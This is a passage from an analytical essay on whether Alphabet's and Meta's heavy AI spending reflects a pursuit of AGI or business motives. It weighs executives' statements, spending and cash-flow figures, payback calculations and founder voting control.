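Alphabet's leaders talk to investors mostly about results. Pichai (2026) opened the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July by saying that revenue had grown 24% and that investment in AI was "redefining what's possible" across the business. He then reported growth in search (17%), YouTube ads (13%) and cloud (82%). Pichai (2026) had opened the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April in the same way, crediting AI for growth in search and cloud, and Pichai opened the *Q4 earnings call* with Gemini 3 and annual revenue above $400 billion for the first time. Two weeks after the July call, he wrote to staff about AGI.

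But companies hold earnings calls to discuss the past quarter, so a company aiming at AGI would begin with revenue, just as a product company would. Google's founders, Page and Brin, did describe their wider ambitions to investors in a letter before the company went public in 2004. They warned that Google wasn't a conventional company and would back speculative projects, such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars in the long run. Even in that letter, they justified such projects by the money they might make.

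Zuckerberg has spoken directly to Meta's investors about superintelligence. In his remarks on the second quarter of 2025, copied in *Just shared Meta's quarterly earnings report* (2025), he made the same claim about self-improving AI as in his letter of that day. He added that Meta could invest heavily in AI because its business was doing well. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates* (2025) reports that in October he told analysts he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab". In January he again named personal superintelligence as the goal, according to Fortune (2026).

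He usually pairs this with good news about the existing company. In Meta (2026), its third-quarter results, he claimed major milestones towards "personal superintelligence for everyone" and then assured investors that the core business was strong. NDTV Profit's *Meta Touts AI Progress While Escalating Its Bet On The Market* (2026) reports that he described the Muse agent in ordinary commercial terms on the call that followed, saying that it had "clear product market fit", meaning that enough people wanted it, and that Meta would now concentrate on expanding it.

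Annual reports are more cautious, partly because investors can sue over misleading statements in them. In its recent reports, Meta states that substantially all its revenue comes from advertising and warns that its AI initiatives may not succeed. Such warnings reveal little about motive, since lawyers would insist on them whatever Zuckerberg wanted.

### Private evidence

Brin's memo is better evidence of what he believed than a speech would be, because people tend to be franker when they don't expect outsiders to read what they write. But it is only slightly better, because he sent it to hundreds of people in an industry full of leaks. The Verge newsletter that printed the memo also reported that Meta had just fired about 20 employees for leaking.

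Cai (2026), in the Reuters report *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, writes that Brin has since used his influence as a founder to direct resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. That fits the theory of AGI in his memo, and it goes further than writing a memo because it takes resources from other work. However, the claim rests on one unnamed source, and Google declined to discuss Brin's role. Google was also behind its rivals in coding, so better coding models would have helped it sell products as well as build AGI.

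Court cases have made some internal messages public. In October 2023, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, wrote to a colleague that their goal had to be GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and that Meta needed to win the race. He wrote this three months before Zuckerberg announced the pursuit of AGI, and it came out in a copyright lawsuit that a group of authors had brought against Meta. Emails from 2017, released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show that OpenAI's founders worried Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator. The emails are good evidence of what Google's rivals feared, but not of what anybody at Google intended.

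The most direct evidence on whether a founder valued AI for its own sake is the reported quarrel between Page and Elon Musk. The two friends argued about AI in the years around Google's purchase of DeepMind. Musk has said that Page called him a "speciesist" for putting the interests of people ahead of those of digital minds. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heard one of the arguments, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

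If these accounts are right, Page wanted more from AI than a better search engine. Tegmark's account matters because Musk is not a neutral witness. Musk later helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and now owns a competing AI company. Page has said little about the quarrel in public. An argument at a party is also limited evidence of how Google decides its budget, and Page gave up his executive role in 2019, before the largest spending began.

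### Two sceptical readings

The table groups the main statements by audience.

| Audience | Google and Alphabet | Facebook and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Growth that AI brings to search, YouTube and cloud (2026) | Personal superintelligence and a strong core business (2025–2026) |
| Staff | Winning the race to AGI (2025); AGI close at hand (2026) | Matching GPT-4 (2023) |
| Students and researchers | A search engine that amounts to AI (2000–2007); limits unknown (2025) | Human-like intelligence (2013); AGI (2024) |
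| Public and policymakers | Building towards AGI (2024) | Superintelligence for everyone (2026) |

Talk of AGI may be mostly recruitment and marketing. Zuckerberg's comment about what the best researchers want supports this, and he published his 2025 letter while Meta was hiring for its new Superintelligence Labs. Suppose a company aiming at AGI has a 90% chance of announcing that aim, and a product company competing for the same researchers has a 70% chance of announcing it too. With these invented figures, an announcement would raise a 50% probability that a company is aiming at AGI to only 56%.

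Recruitment explains Page's early remarks less well. He was speaking to students and scientists, whom Google wanted to hire, but AI wasn't an obvious way to attract them, and he complained in 2007 that AI had an undeservedly bad reputation. A promise made to attract researchers can also become a real commitment. People who join a laboratory to build AGI expect to get the chips they need to attempt it and may leave if they don't, so the company ends up spending much as it would if it had meant the promise from the start.

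Products seem to be a real aim at Google, whatever else its leaders want, and not mainly a way to reassure shareholders. Its leaders also talk about products when shareholders aren't the audience. Brin's memo asked for better products, and Pichai and Hassabis both boasted to staff about the Gemini app.

This reading fits Meta even less well, because Zuckerberg offers shareholders the more speculative goal himself. He controls the votes, so they can't stop him, but he still has reasons to care about the share price. NDTV Profit reports that Meta struggled to persuade investors to accept its rising costs, and that it plans to use its new class of shares to raise money, pay employees and perhaps buy companies. His remark about the strength of the core business was probably meant to reassure investors, but it was true of revenue, which rose 26% from the year before. Investors can't check his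 progress towards personal superintelligence the way they can check revenue in the accounts, because neither his letter nor his essay explains how anyone would know Meta had achieved it.

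## How much of the spending can the present business explain?

Until 2026, Alphabet and Meta paid for all their AI spending out of their existing businesses. In 2025 they still had a combined free cash flow of about $117 billion, which is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure. By the third quarter of 2026, both were spending more on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets than their operations brought in. On rough assumptions, present returns can justify about half of Meta's spending and most of Alphabet's, largely because cloud customers pay for Alphabet's machines.

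### What the companies spend

All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Alphabet revenue | Alphabet capital expenditure | Alphabet free cash flow | Meta revenue | Meta capital expenditure | Meta free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 307.4 | 32.3 | 69.5 | 134.9 | 28.1 | 43.0 |
| 2024 | 350.0 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 164.5 | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| 2025 | 402.8 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 201.0 | 72.2 | 43.6 |
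| Q3 2025 | 102.3 | 24.0 | about 24.5 | 51.2 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 127.6 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 64.6 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the companies' annual results. The 2025 cash flows come from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) and Meta's results for that year (Meta, 2026). For the latest quarter, Alphabet's figures come from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), which gives them to the nearest million, and Meta's come from Meta (2026).

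Alphabet spent about 10 cents of each dollar of revenue on long-lived assets in 2023 and 40 cents in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's spending rose from 21 cents to 54. Neither company reports AI as a separate line, so these figures include ordinary servers and offices. They also leave out researchers' pay, which counts as a running cost.

Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the third quarter, according to International Business Times UK. Without that payment, its free cash flow for the quarter would still have been about minus $3.9 billion. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter. Meta's free cash flow had shrunk to $784 million by then, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

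Alphabet began 2026 expecting to spend $175–185 billion. It raised the range to $180–190 billion in April, as S&P Global (2026) reported, and to $195–205 billion in July. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, The Business Times reports, which leaves $49–59 billion for the last three months. Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in the third quarter, so its free cash flow will probably fall much further unless some of the spending slips into 2027.

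Both companies expect to keep spending heavily in 2027, but neither has given a figure. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, expects capital expenditure to "increase significantly", according to TheWrap (2026). Meta is still working out its budget and expects to keep "investing aggressively". Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, told clients that the technology industry would spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, up from $404 billion in 2025.

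Alphabet has already committed to spending well beyond 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, more than twice its 2025 revenue. They cover chips, servers and electricity, as well as video rights. Alphabet has signed another $130.5 billion of data centre and energy supply leases that haven't yet started. It may therefore struggle to cut spending quickly if demand disappoints.

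Both companies are turning to outside money. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, although it ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, compared with Meta's $82.5 billion. Meta's new class of non-voting shares will let it raise more money, and EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports that a Meta filing mentions a potential need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

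### What AI returns to Meta

Meta's advertising revenue in the third quarter was $63.06 billion, 26% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta showed 10% more ads, and the average price of an ad rose 14%, so price contributed somewhat more than volume. Together, the two increases give growth of about 25% ($1.10 \times 1.14 = 1.254$), which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

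AI could have raised both the number of ads Meta showed and their price. Daily users grew only 3%, while each person saw about 7% more ads, perhaps because better recommendations kept people scrolling longer. Better prediction can also raise the price, since advertisers will pay more to reach somebody who is more likely to buy. But Meta can also show more ads by putting them closer together, and prices rise when more advertisers compete for the same people.

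Meta has published more direct evidence about Advantage+, its automated advertising tools. An advertiser sets a goal and a budget and leaves much of the choice of audience and placement to software. The tools rely partly on GEM, a large model that predicts how people will respond to ads. Meta credits GEM with 18.9% more conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) across its apps and 12% more clicks per ad shown (Rijo, 2026, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*).

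The gains Meta reported for the third quarter alone were mostly smaller. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*, an expansion of GEM raised conversions by 1.7% in campaigns that send people to other sites and by 9.6% inside apps. Another model, the Generative Recommender, raised conversions by nearly 2% in the audiences it targeted on Facebook. These percentages refer to different groups of ads, so they can't be added together. Meta also made the measurements itself, and Rijo questions how much of the GEM claim advertisers can check.

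More conversions don't automatically mean more revenue for Meta. An advertiser with a fixed budget of $1,000 gets more sales but pays Meta the same until it decides the ads deserve a bigger budget. If advertisers raised their spending in line with a 1.7% gain in conversions across all of Meta's ads, Meta would earn about $4.3 billion more a year. It would need about eight such gains to raise ad revenue by 15%, which is plausible for a company that constantly updates its models.

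So far, Meta's costs are growing faster than its revenue. Excluding a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, its costs rose 36% in a year while its operating profit rose 11%, and its operating margin fell from 40% to 35%.

Meta told investors that using AI to improve advertising already brings in "substantial incremental advertising revenue", but that the work of Meta Superintelligence Labs will take longer to produce returns. The Muse agent is part of that work. About a quarter of the people who have set it up use it on any given day, but AdExchanger concludes that it isn't making money yet. Zuckerberg expects it to become ten times cheaper to run within a year.

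### What AI returns to Google's advertising

Google reported that paid clicks on its search ads rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in search revenue. Google's AI features seem to be encouraging people to search more. Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

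The additional searches bring in less money than ordinary ones. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), then 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Part of the reason is AI Mode, a conversational version of search that carries fewer ads. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, acknowledged that this had contributed to the slowdown, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Google is now trying to close the gap by extending ads in AI Mode to 10 more markets, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*.

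AI has also helped Google's ads in less visible ways. Schindler told investors in February that Google had used Gemini to improve its understanding of queries almost every month for two years. The models can match ads to long, complicated searches that were previously hard to earn money from. This benefit comes from a general-purpose model, and Google would lose it if it built only click predictors. But overall ad revenue grew just 10.5% in the quarter, while capital expenditure more than doubled, so advertising can't explain much of the recent increase in Alphabet's spending.

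### Cloud customers and rival laboratories

Google Cloud can explain much more of the spending. Its quarterly revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Google kept 48% of the added revenue as operating profit. Revenue growth sped up from 48% in the last quarter of 2025 to 63%, 82% and then 103% in the next three quarters. At the end of September, Alphabet had $567.7 billion of signed business still to deliver, most of it for cloud customers. The cloud backlog was $240 billion at the end of 2025.

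The connection between spending and revenue is much clearer here than in advertising, because a customer can't rent a chip that Google hasn't bought. The connection isn't perfect, because Google also sells TPUs for use in other companies' data centres. Those chips aren't part of Google's long-lived assets, so the profit on them is a return on Google's chip design, not on the capital expenditure in the table.

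Some of Google's cloud customers compete with it to build the best models. Alphabet told investors in February that its AI chips serve "the leading frontier AI labs". One of those labs is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On an October 2025 earnings call, Pichai welcomed Anthropic's plan to use up to 1 million TPUs, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, without votes or a board seat, according to court documents that became public in 2025. If Anthropic does well, Google gains as its supplier and as its shareholder. But the value of such stakes can swing widely. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier. ABC Color, citing CNBC, attributes the loss to SpaceX and Anthropic, while TheWrap mentions only SpaceX.

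When Google owns shares in an AI laboratory that also buys its cloud services, demand can look stronger than it is. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which then spends $8 billion of it renting Google's computers. Google reports $8 billion of cloud revenue, but that money came from its own investment. In return, it has shares in the laboratory, and it must also cover the cost of running the computers. Cloud revenue is good evidence of outside demand only to the extent that laboratories pay with money from their own customers or other investors.

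Google has taken on a related risk by giving $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. It may have to pay if the tenants can't. If AI laboratories ran short of money, Google could lose cloud revenue, have to honour guarantees and find its shares in the laboratories worth less, all at once.

These dealings are evidence that Alphabet cares about more than reaching AGI first. A company with only that aim would have good reason to keep scarce chips for its own researchers, but Google is letting a direct rival use enormous numbers of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since cloud income helps pay for Google's research and Google may rent out only the chips its researchers can't use. The stake in Anthropic also looks mostly financial, because it would give Alphabet a share of the profits if Anthropic pulled ahead but no say in what Anthropic built.

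### A payback sum for Meta

A company that spends $C$ on machines and wants its money back over $n$ years, with a yearly return of $r$, needs a yearly profit of

$$A = C \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

For Meta, we can set $C$ to $140 billion, the middle of its range for 2026. Five years is a reasonable guess at how long an AI chip stays worth running, although buildings last much longer. Shareholders might hope to earn roughly 10% elsewhere at similar risk. With these values, the formula gives about $37 billion a year. Meta's advertising revenue is $252 billion a year, based on four times the third quarter's figure. If every dollar of additional revenue were profit, Meta would need 15% more advertising revenue. If half went on running costs such as electricity and staff, it would need 29% more.

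The result depends a good deal on how long the machines last.

| Assumptions | Yearly profit needed | Additional ad revenue if all is profit | Additional ad revenue if half is profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years at 10% | $37 billion | 15% | 29% |
| 3 years at 10% | $56 billion | 22% | 45% |
| 8 years at 10% | $26 billion | 10% | 21% |
| 5 years at 15% | $42 billion | 17% | 33% |

All of this pays for one year's spending. If Meta spent $140 billion every year for five years, it would need about $185 billion of additional annual profit by the end. If that profit came from advertising, and half of the additional revenue was profit, Meta would have to increase ad revenue by about 20% a year for five years, with all of that growth coming from the AI spending.

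Meta's 2025 spending is a fairer test because the machines it bought have had time to generate some income. Meta spent $72 billion that year, which requires about $19 billion in annual profit on the original assumptions. Its annualized advertising revenue is now about $52 billion higher than it was a year ago. If half of that increase is profit, AI must have caused about 73% of the growth for the 2025 spending to have met that requirement so far.

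Nobody outside Meta can tell whether it did, because growth alone doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2024 and again in 2025, when it was spending much less. If recent spending caused only the increase in growth from 22% to 26%, it has added about $8 billion a year in revenue and $4 billion in profit, well short of $19 billion. That estimate is probably too low, since AI also contributed to the earlier growth, and large companies usually find it harder to keep growing at the same rate. Meta could estimate the effect much better by leaving a random group of users on last year's models and comparing what it earned from them with what it earned from other users.

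### The same sum for Google's cloud

The midpoint of Alphabet's spending range for 2026 is $200 billion, which would require about $53 billion of profit a year on the same terms. If half the machines serve cloud customers, Google Cloud would have to earn about $26 billion more profit a year. Its revenue is running at $123 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by 21% if all the added revenue were profit, or by 43% (about $53 billion) if half were. Its yearly revenue has risen by about $62 billion in the past twelve months, so another increase of that size would be enough.

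The 2025 figures are even more favourable. Alphabet spent $91 billion that year on everything, including machines for search and for its own researchers. To justify that spending, it would need to earn $24 billion a year from it. Google Cloud's operating profit alone is running $30 billion a year higher than it was. This is a stricter test than the one applied to Meta above, because operating profit is measured after deducting part of the machines' cost. But some of the gain came from selling chips and from machines that Google bought in 2026, and the profits would have to last five years.

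### How much remains unexplained

The remainder can be estimated by subtracting two amounts from each company's spending. The first is what the company spent in 2023, $28 billion for Meta and $32 billion for Alphabet, as a rough allowance for keeping its existing services running. The second is the spending that present returns could repay over five years at 10%. For advertising, those returns are half the past year's growth in revenue, multiplied by the share of that growth that AI caused. For Google, they also include the whole rise in cloud profit, because customers are paying directly for the machines.

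| Share of ad growth that AI caused | Unexplained at Meta, of $140 billion | Unexplained at Alphabet, of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $87 billion (62%) | $39 billion (19%) |
| Half | $63 billion (45%) | $24 billion (12%) |
| All | $13 billion (10%) | None |

Half seems a reasonable middle case, though there is little evidence for any particular share. Alphabet's figure also depends on how much of its cloud profit came from selling chips. If chip sales accounted for a third of the increase, the unexplained amount in the middle case would rise from $24 billion to about $62 billion, or 31%. Even then, Meta would have the larger unexplained share.

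The spending that present business can't explain may have purposes other than AGI. A company that builds data centres ahead of demand will seem to be spending too much for its present income, and Meta may expect to use them for Muse, for customers of its models or for better ads. It may also be misjudging the demand, or spending for strategic reasons such as protecting its existing business. The spending that present business does explain can also support AGI research, because Google's researchers can train a model on the same kind of chip that a cloud customer rents. Meta says it can move its computing capacity between model training, its core business and new products. That flexibility makes the spending less risky, but it also makes its purpose harder to identify from the accounts.

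### What investors think

Investors who support the spending can point to Meta's 26% growth, which is unusually fast for a company of its size, and to the contracts Google's cloud customers have already signed. Meta's shares rose more than 5% after hours on 21 October, when it published its results. *Meta-Aktie tiefer* (2026) reports that JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth saw the first successes of Meta's investment in AI and pointed to the good reception of Muse. Alphabet's shares had risen in April when cloud growth beat expectations, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth* (2026).

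Sceptics worry about cash and about costs that haven't yet appeared in the accounts. A company pays for a chip at once, but in its accounts it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. This yearly charge is called depreciation. If Alphabet spread a $200 billion cost evenly over five years, it would deduct $40 billion a year, about a quarter of its present operating profit, and next year's purchases would add to that. Ashkenazi warned in April that depreciation and energy costs would continue to hold down profits.

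Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Issuing new shares also reduces existing shareholders' share of the company. Otto wrote that Meta's investors still wanted a clearer idea of how the spending would produce returns.

Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% on 29 October, the day after it reported results, cutting its market value by close to $500 billion. Meta's shares rose, although Alphabet has the business that is most obviously earning money from AI. Share prices respond to how results compare with forecasts, and Meta's revenue was higher than analysts had expected, while Alphabet fell short on advertising, earnings per share and free cash flow. A one-day move is therefore weak evidence of whether either company's data centres will pay for themselves.

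Doubtful investors can't outvote the founders, but they can make the spending more expensive by selling their shares. If the share price falls, Alphabet or Meta has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount, and the founders' stakes shrink along with everyone else's.

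## Why would they spend more than the present business needs?

In October 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors she expected capital expenditure to grow in 2026 to support Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI behind ads and recommendations, and work unrelated to AI (Meta, 2025). The labs' needs were growing the most, although their work would take the longest to produce returns.

A company can have good reasons to spend more than its present business needs. It may want to protect that business from a new kind of rival, control the next device people use, attract researchers, or reduce the risk of adopting the technology too late. Its founders may also believe in the technology and hold enough shareholder votes to fund it. Every reason except the founders' belief would make sense for a company that cared about AGI only as a source of profit.

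### Defence against a new kind of rival

Google earns its search revenue when people look through a page of results that includes ads. A chatbot can answer a question without showing that page, and when an agent does the shopping, nobody looks at the ads. If people take their questions to a rival's chatbot, Google also loses the record of what they searched for and clicked.

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai later said he hadn't issued one himself. But in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Hassabis has acknowledged 2023 was a wake-up call. Hassabis said, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," and called Google's position a "classic innovator's dilemma", in which a successful company holds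 back a new product because it would take sales from an old one, and a competitor then launches it instead.

Suppose a search earns Google 10 cents on average and an answer from its own chatbot earns 4. Each question that moves from search to the chatbot costs Google 6 cents, while one that goes to a rival costs it 10. With these invented figures, Google gains by offering the chatbot if more than 60% of the questions the chatbot answers would otherwise have gone to a rival.

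Google has accepted this kind of cost by expanding AI Mode, which carries fewer ads than ordinary search. Investors have also taken the threat seriously. In May 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in court that searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time, which he attributed to AI. Alphabet's shares fell about 7% that day, although Google replied that its total queries were still growing.

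The threat to Meta is that a rival with a better video model could use it to start a competing feed. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, in September 2025, and OpenAI released a similar app, Sora, within days. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that social media had begun with posts from friends and then added posts from creators, and that AI would now add another huge body of content.

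So far neither company has lost much. Google's search revenue is still growing, and Meta (2026) reports that the time people spent on Instagram grew by more than 10%. The danger may still have been real, since the spending may be what kept people there. But to defend its products, a company needs only a model about as good as its rivals', and it could rent one. Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Google and Meta have more reason than Apple to own their models, because they sell attention and chatbots compete for it. Even so, defence doesn't explain why Zuckerberg wants Meta to be the leading laboratory, or why Google is building so much for cloud customers.

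### Control of the next device

Meta reaches nearly all its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and either company can change the rules for apps. Apple did so in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, which made it harder for Facebook to tell which ads had led to a purchase. In February 2022 David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, estimated that the change would cost Meta about $10 billion in revenue that year.

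Meta would be less exposed if people reached its services through a device of its own. In July 2026 Zuckerberg called glasses "the ideal form factor" for personal superintelligence, because they can help the wearer all day without interrupting what they are doing. heise online's *Mark Zuckerberg considers "bursting of the AI bubble" possible* reports that he expects the profit to come from what people develop around the glasses, rather than from the glasses themselves. Meta had then made only a few hundred thousand of its $800 display glasses, which sold out in almost every store within 48 hours.

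Glasses have no keyboard and at most a small screen, so the wearer has to rely on an assistant. A company that controls the assistant can influence which shop or app the wearer uses, much as Apple and Google can on phones. If Meta licensed its assistant from Google, it would depend on Google's assistant instead of Apple's and Google's phones.

But Meta spends too little on the glasses to explain the data centres. It expects Reality Labs, its division for glasses and virtual reality headsets, to lose $18–19 billion in 2026, about an eighth of its planned capital expenditure. Much of that loss comes from spending on staff and product development. Facebook was also trying to own the next device years before it had a large language model, when it bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014. The glasses already run Muse Spark, which is far from superintelligence.

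Google needs a new device less because it owns Android, but it still pays for access to other companies' devices. Court documents show that it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. If people asked for Gemini by name, Google might not have to pay so much.

### Recruitment

Few people have trained a frontier model, and those who have can choose their employer. Many of them want to work on AGI. A company that offers them only ad prediction work may fail to hire them, even if it only wants better ad prediction.

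AI laboratories were already recruiting in this way in 2015. *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI* (Higginbotham, 2015) reports a fear that Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were attracting machine-learning researchers by promising work on complex social problems. The analyst Ben Thompson suggested that OpenAI's founding announcement could be read as a recruiting ad. Apple reportedly struggled to hire experts, partly because it didn't want to share its research.

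Computing power is part of what Meta offers recruits. Zuckerberg told the technology site The Information in July 2025 that recruits were asking for as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. They also wanted money, and Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race* (2025) mentions that Zuckerberg made nine-figure offers to top researchers. An ambitious aim gave Meta little advantage in recruiting because OpenAI and Google could promise the same.

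Recruitment can't explain spending on this scale, though it can explain why Meta announces an ambitious aim and gives its researchers plenty of chips. If Meta paid 50 researchers $200 million each over four years, it would spend $2.5 billion a year on them, less than 2% of the $140 billion in capital expenditure it plans for 2026. Meta wouldn't buy that many machines to attract 50 people unless it also wanted the work they would do with them.

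### Insurance against being late

In July 2024, Alphabet was spending $13 billion a quarter on long-lived assets. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Ross Sandler of Barclays asked Pichai whether the industry might soon have built too much. Pichai answered that for Google the "risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said Google could use any excess machines elsewhere in the company for a long time. Alphabet now spends about four times as much each quarter.

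In October 2025, Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that some people expected superintelligence within a few years, and others in five, seven or more. He wanted to build early so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the spare capacity for ads and recommendations, which he described as "compute-starved". It could also sell capacity to other companies. At worst, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too soon. It would then slow construction and accept some loss from depreciation until it needed the extra capacity.

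Zuckerberg had discussed the risk of overspending a month earlier in a podcast interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025). He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate (quoted in Fortune, 2025), but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If a company planned for superintelligence in five years and it turned out to be possible in three, the company would be badly placed for what he considered the most important technology in history.

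The argument depends on unequal losses, which a small invented example makes clear. A company can build now or wait. If it builds and superintelligence doesn't come early, it has wasted 100 but recovers 60 by using or selling the machines, so it loses 40. If it waits and superintelligence does come early, it loses 400. Otherwise it loses nothing. With $p$ as the chance of early superintelligence, building has the smaller expected loss when

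$$40(1-p) < 400p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{40}{440} \approx 9\%.$$

If the company recovers nothing, the loss from overbuilding is 100 and the threshold rises to $100/500$, or 20%. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Loss from being late | 60 recovered | 30 recovered | Nothing recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 41% | 50% |
| 400 | 9% | 15% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 7% | 9% |

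Heavy spending therefore doesn't show that a company's leaders think early superintelligence is likely. With a loss of 400 from being late and 60 recovered, they would build whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%. The spending also doesn't show that they want superintelligence for its own sake, because they might only fear that a rival would use it to take their business.

The figure of 60 recovered is more plausible for Google than for Meta, because Google has cloud customers. NDTV Profit's *Meta’s Higher Spending In Pursuit of AI Payoff Shakes Investors* (2025) pointed out that Meta had no cloud business, and its shares fell about 8% after Zuckerberg made his case. By July 2026 he could report offers for Meta's computing capacity at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". On those terms, Meta would lose nothing by building too much. But outsiders made these offers during a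 shortage. If demand for AI collapsed, Meta would have more capacity to sell but would get less for it, because everyone else would be selling too.

Meta can also prepare for early superintelligence more cheaply than by filling data centres with chips. Li told investors in October 2025 that Meta was preparing sites where it could add capacity quickly, and making partnerships that gave it options on future computing power. Land and buildings keep their value longer than chips, so Meta would waste less on them if superintelligence came late.

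The loss from being late is much harder to estimate than the loss from overbuilding. If 100 stands for the $200 billion Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend, 400 stands for $800 billion, a little under half of Meta's market value in October 2026. Google's history suggests that being late can cost much less. It was behind OpenAI in 2023, yet Alphabet's shares rose about 65% in 2025, which Lichtenberg attributes to Gemini 3 and a popular image model. If the loss from being late is only 100, the chance of early superintelligence must be at least 29% to justify building.

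Zuckerberg could reply that superintelligence would be different, because a system that improved itself might give its owner a lead nobody could close. But his case would then depend on a specific belief about what superintelligence would do, as well as on caution. And if the feared loss is large enough, the same reasoning justifies almost any amount of spending, however unlikely the loss is.

The example also assumes that a company that builds early will succeed, but it may still fail to make a leading model. If building early therefore only halves the loss from early superintelligence, from 400 to 200, the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%, or to 33% if the company recovers nothing. In 2025, Meta had good reason to worry about such a failure because it was rebuilding its AI team.

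### Founders who can't be outvoted

Zuckerberg later described how he made the decision in an October 2026 interview on the Cheeky Pint podcast, alongside Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI unit. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* reports that he recalled telling Wang that Meta was about to write a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion" and asking whether he was sure it would work. Wang could offer only a "vibe report" on the team's progress. Li warned them several times that failure would be enormously expensive, but they went ahead.

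At most companies, a finance chief with such doubts could hope for support from the board or shareholders. Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, so neither could overrule him for long. The story shows that he was willing to take a very large risk on weak evidence, but not why. Both a firm believer in superintelligence and someone who merely accepted the insurance argument would have spent the money.

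Meta's plan for non-voting shares shows how much Zuckerberg values his voting control. *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (Méndez, 2026) reports that Meta expected to start raising the hundreds of billions of dollars it needs as early as autumn 2026. Borrowing so much could hurt its credit rating, so it wanted to be able to sell shares. Zuckerberg told a special committee of the board that he wouldn't support a large share sale that reduced his voting control, according to CNA. He also rejected the committee's proposal that his extra votes end if he died, left the company or sold much of his stake. Ordinary shareholders had no vote on the plan because he could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

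AI was one reason for the new shares, and a proposed wealth tax was another. Proposition 40, on California's November 2026 ballot, proposed a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. Méndez estimates Zuckerberg's fortune at about $240 billion, on which the tax would be about $12 billion. The plan lets Zuckerberg sell a tenth of his economic stake at once, worth about $24 billion, without giving up any votes. In return he agreed to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years.

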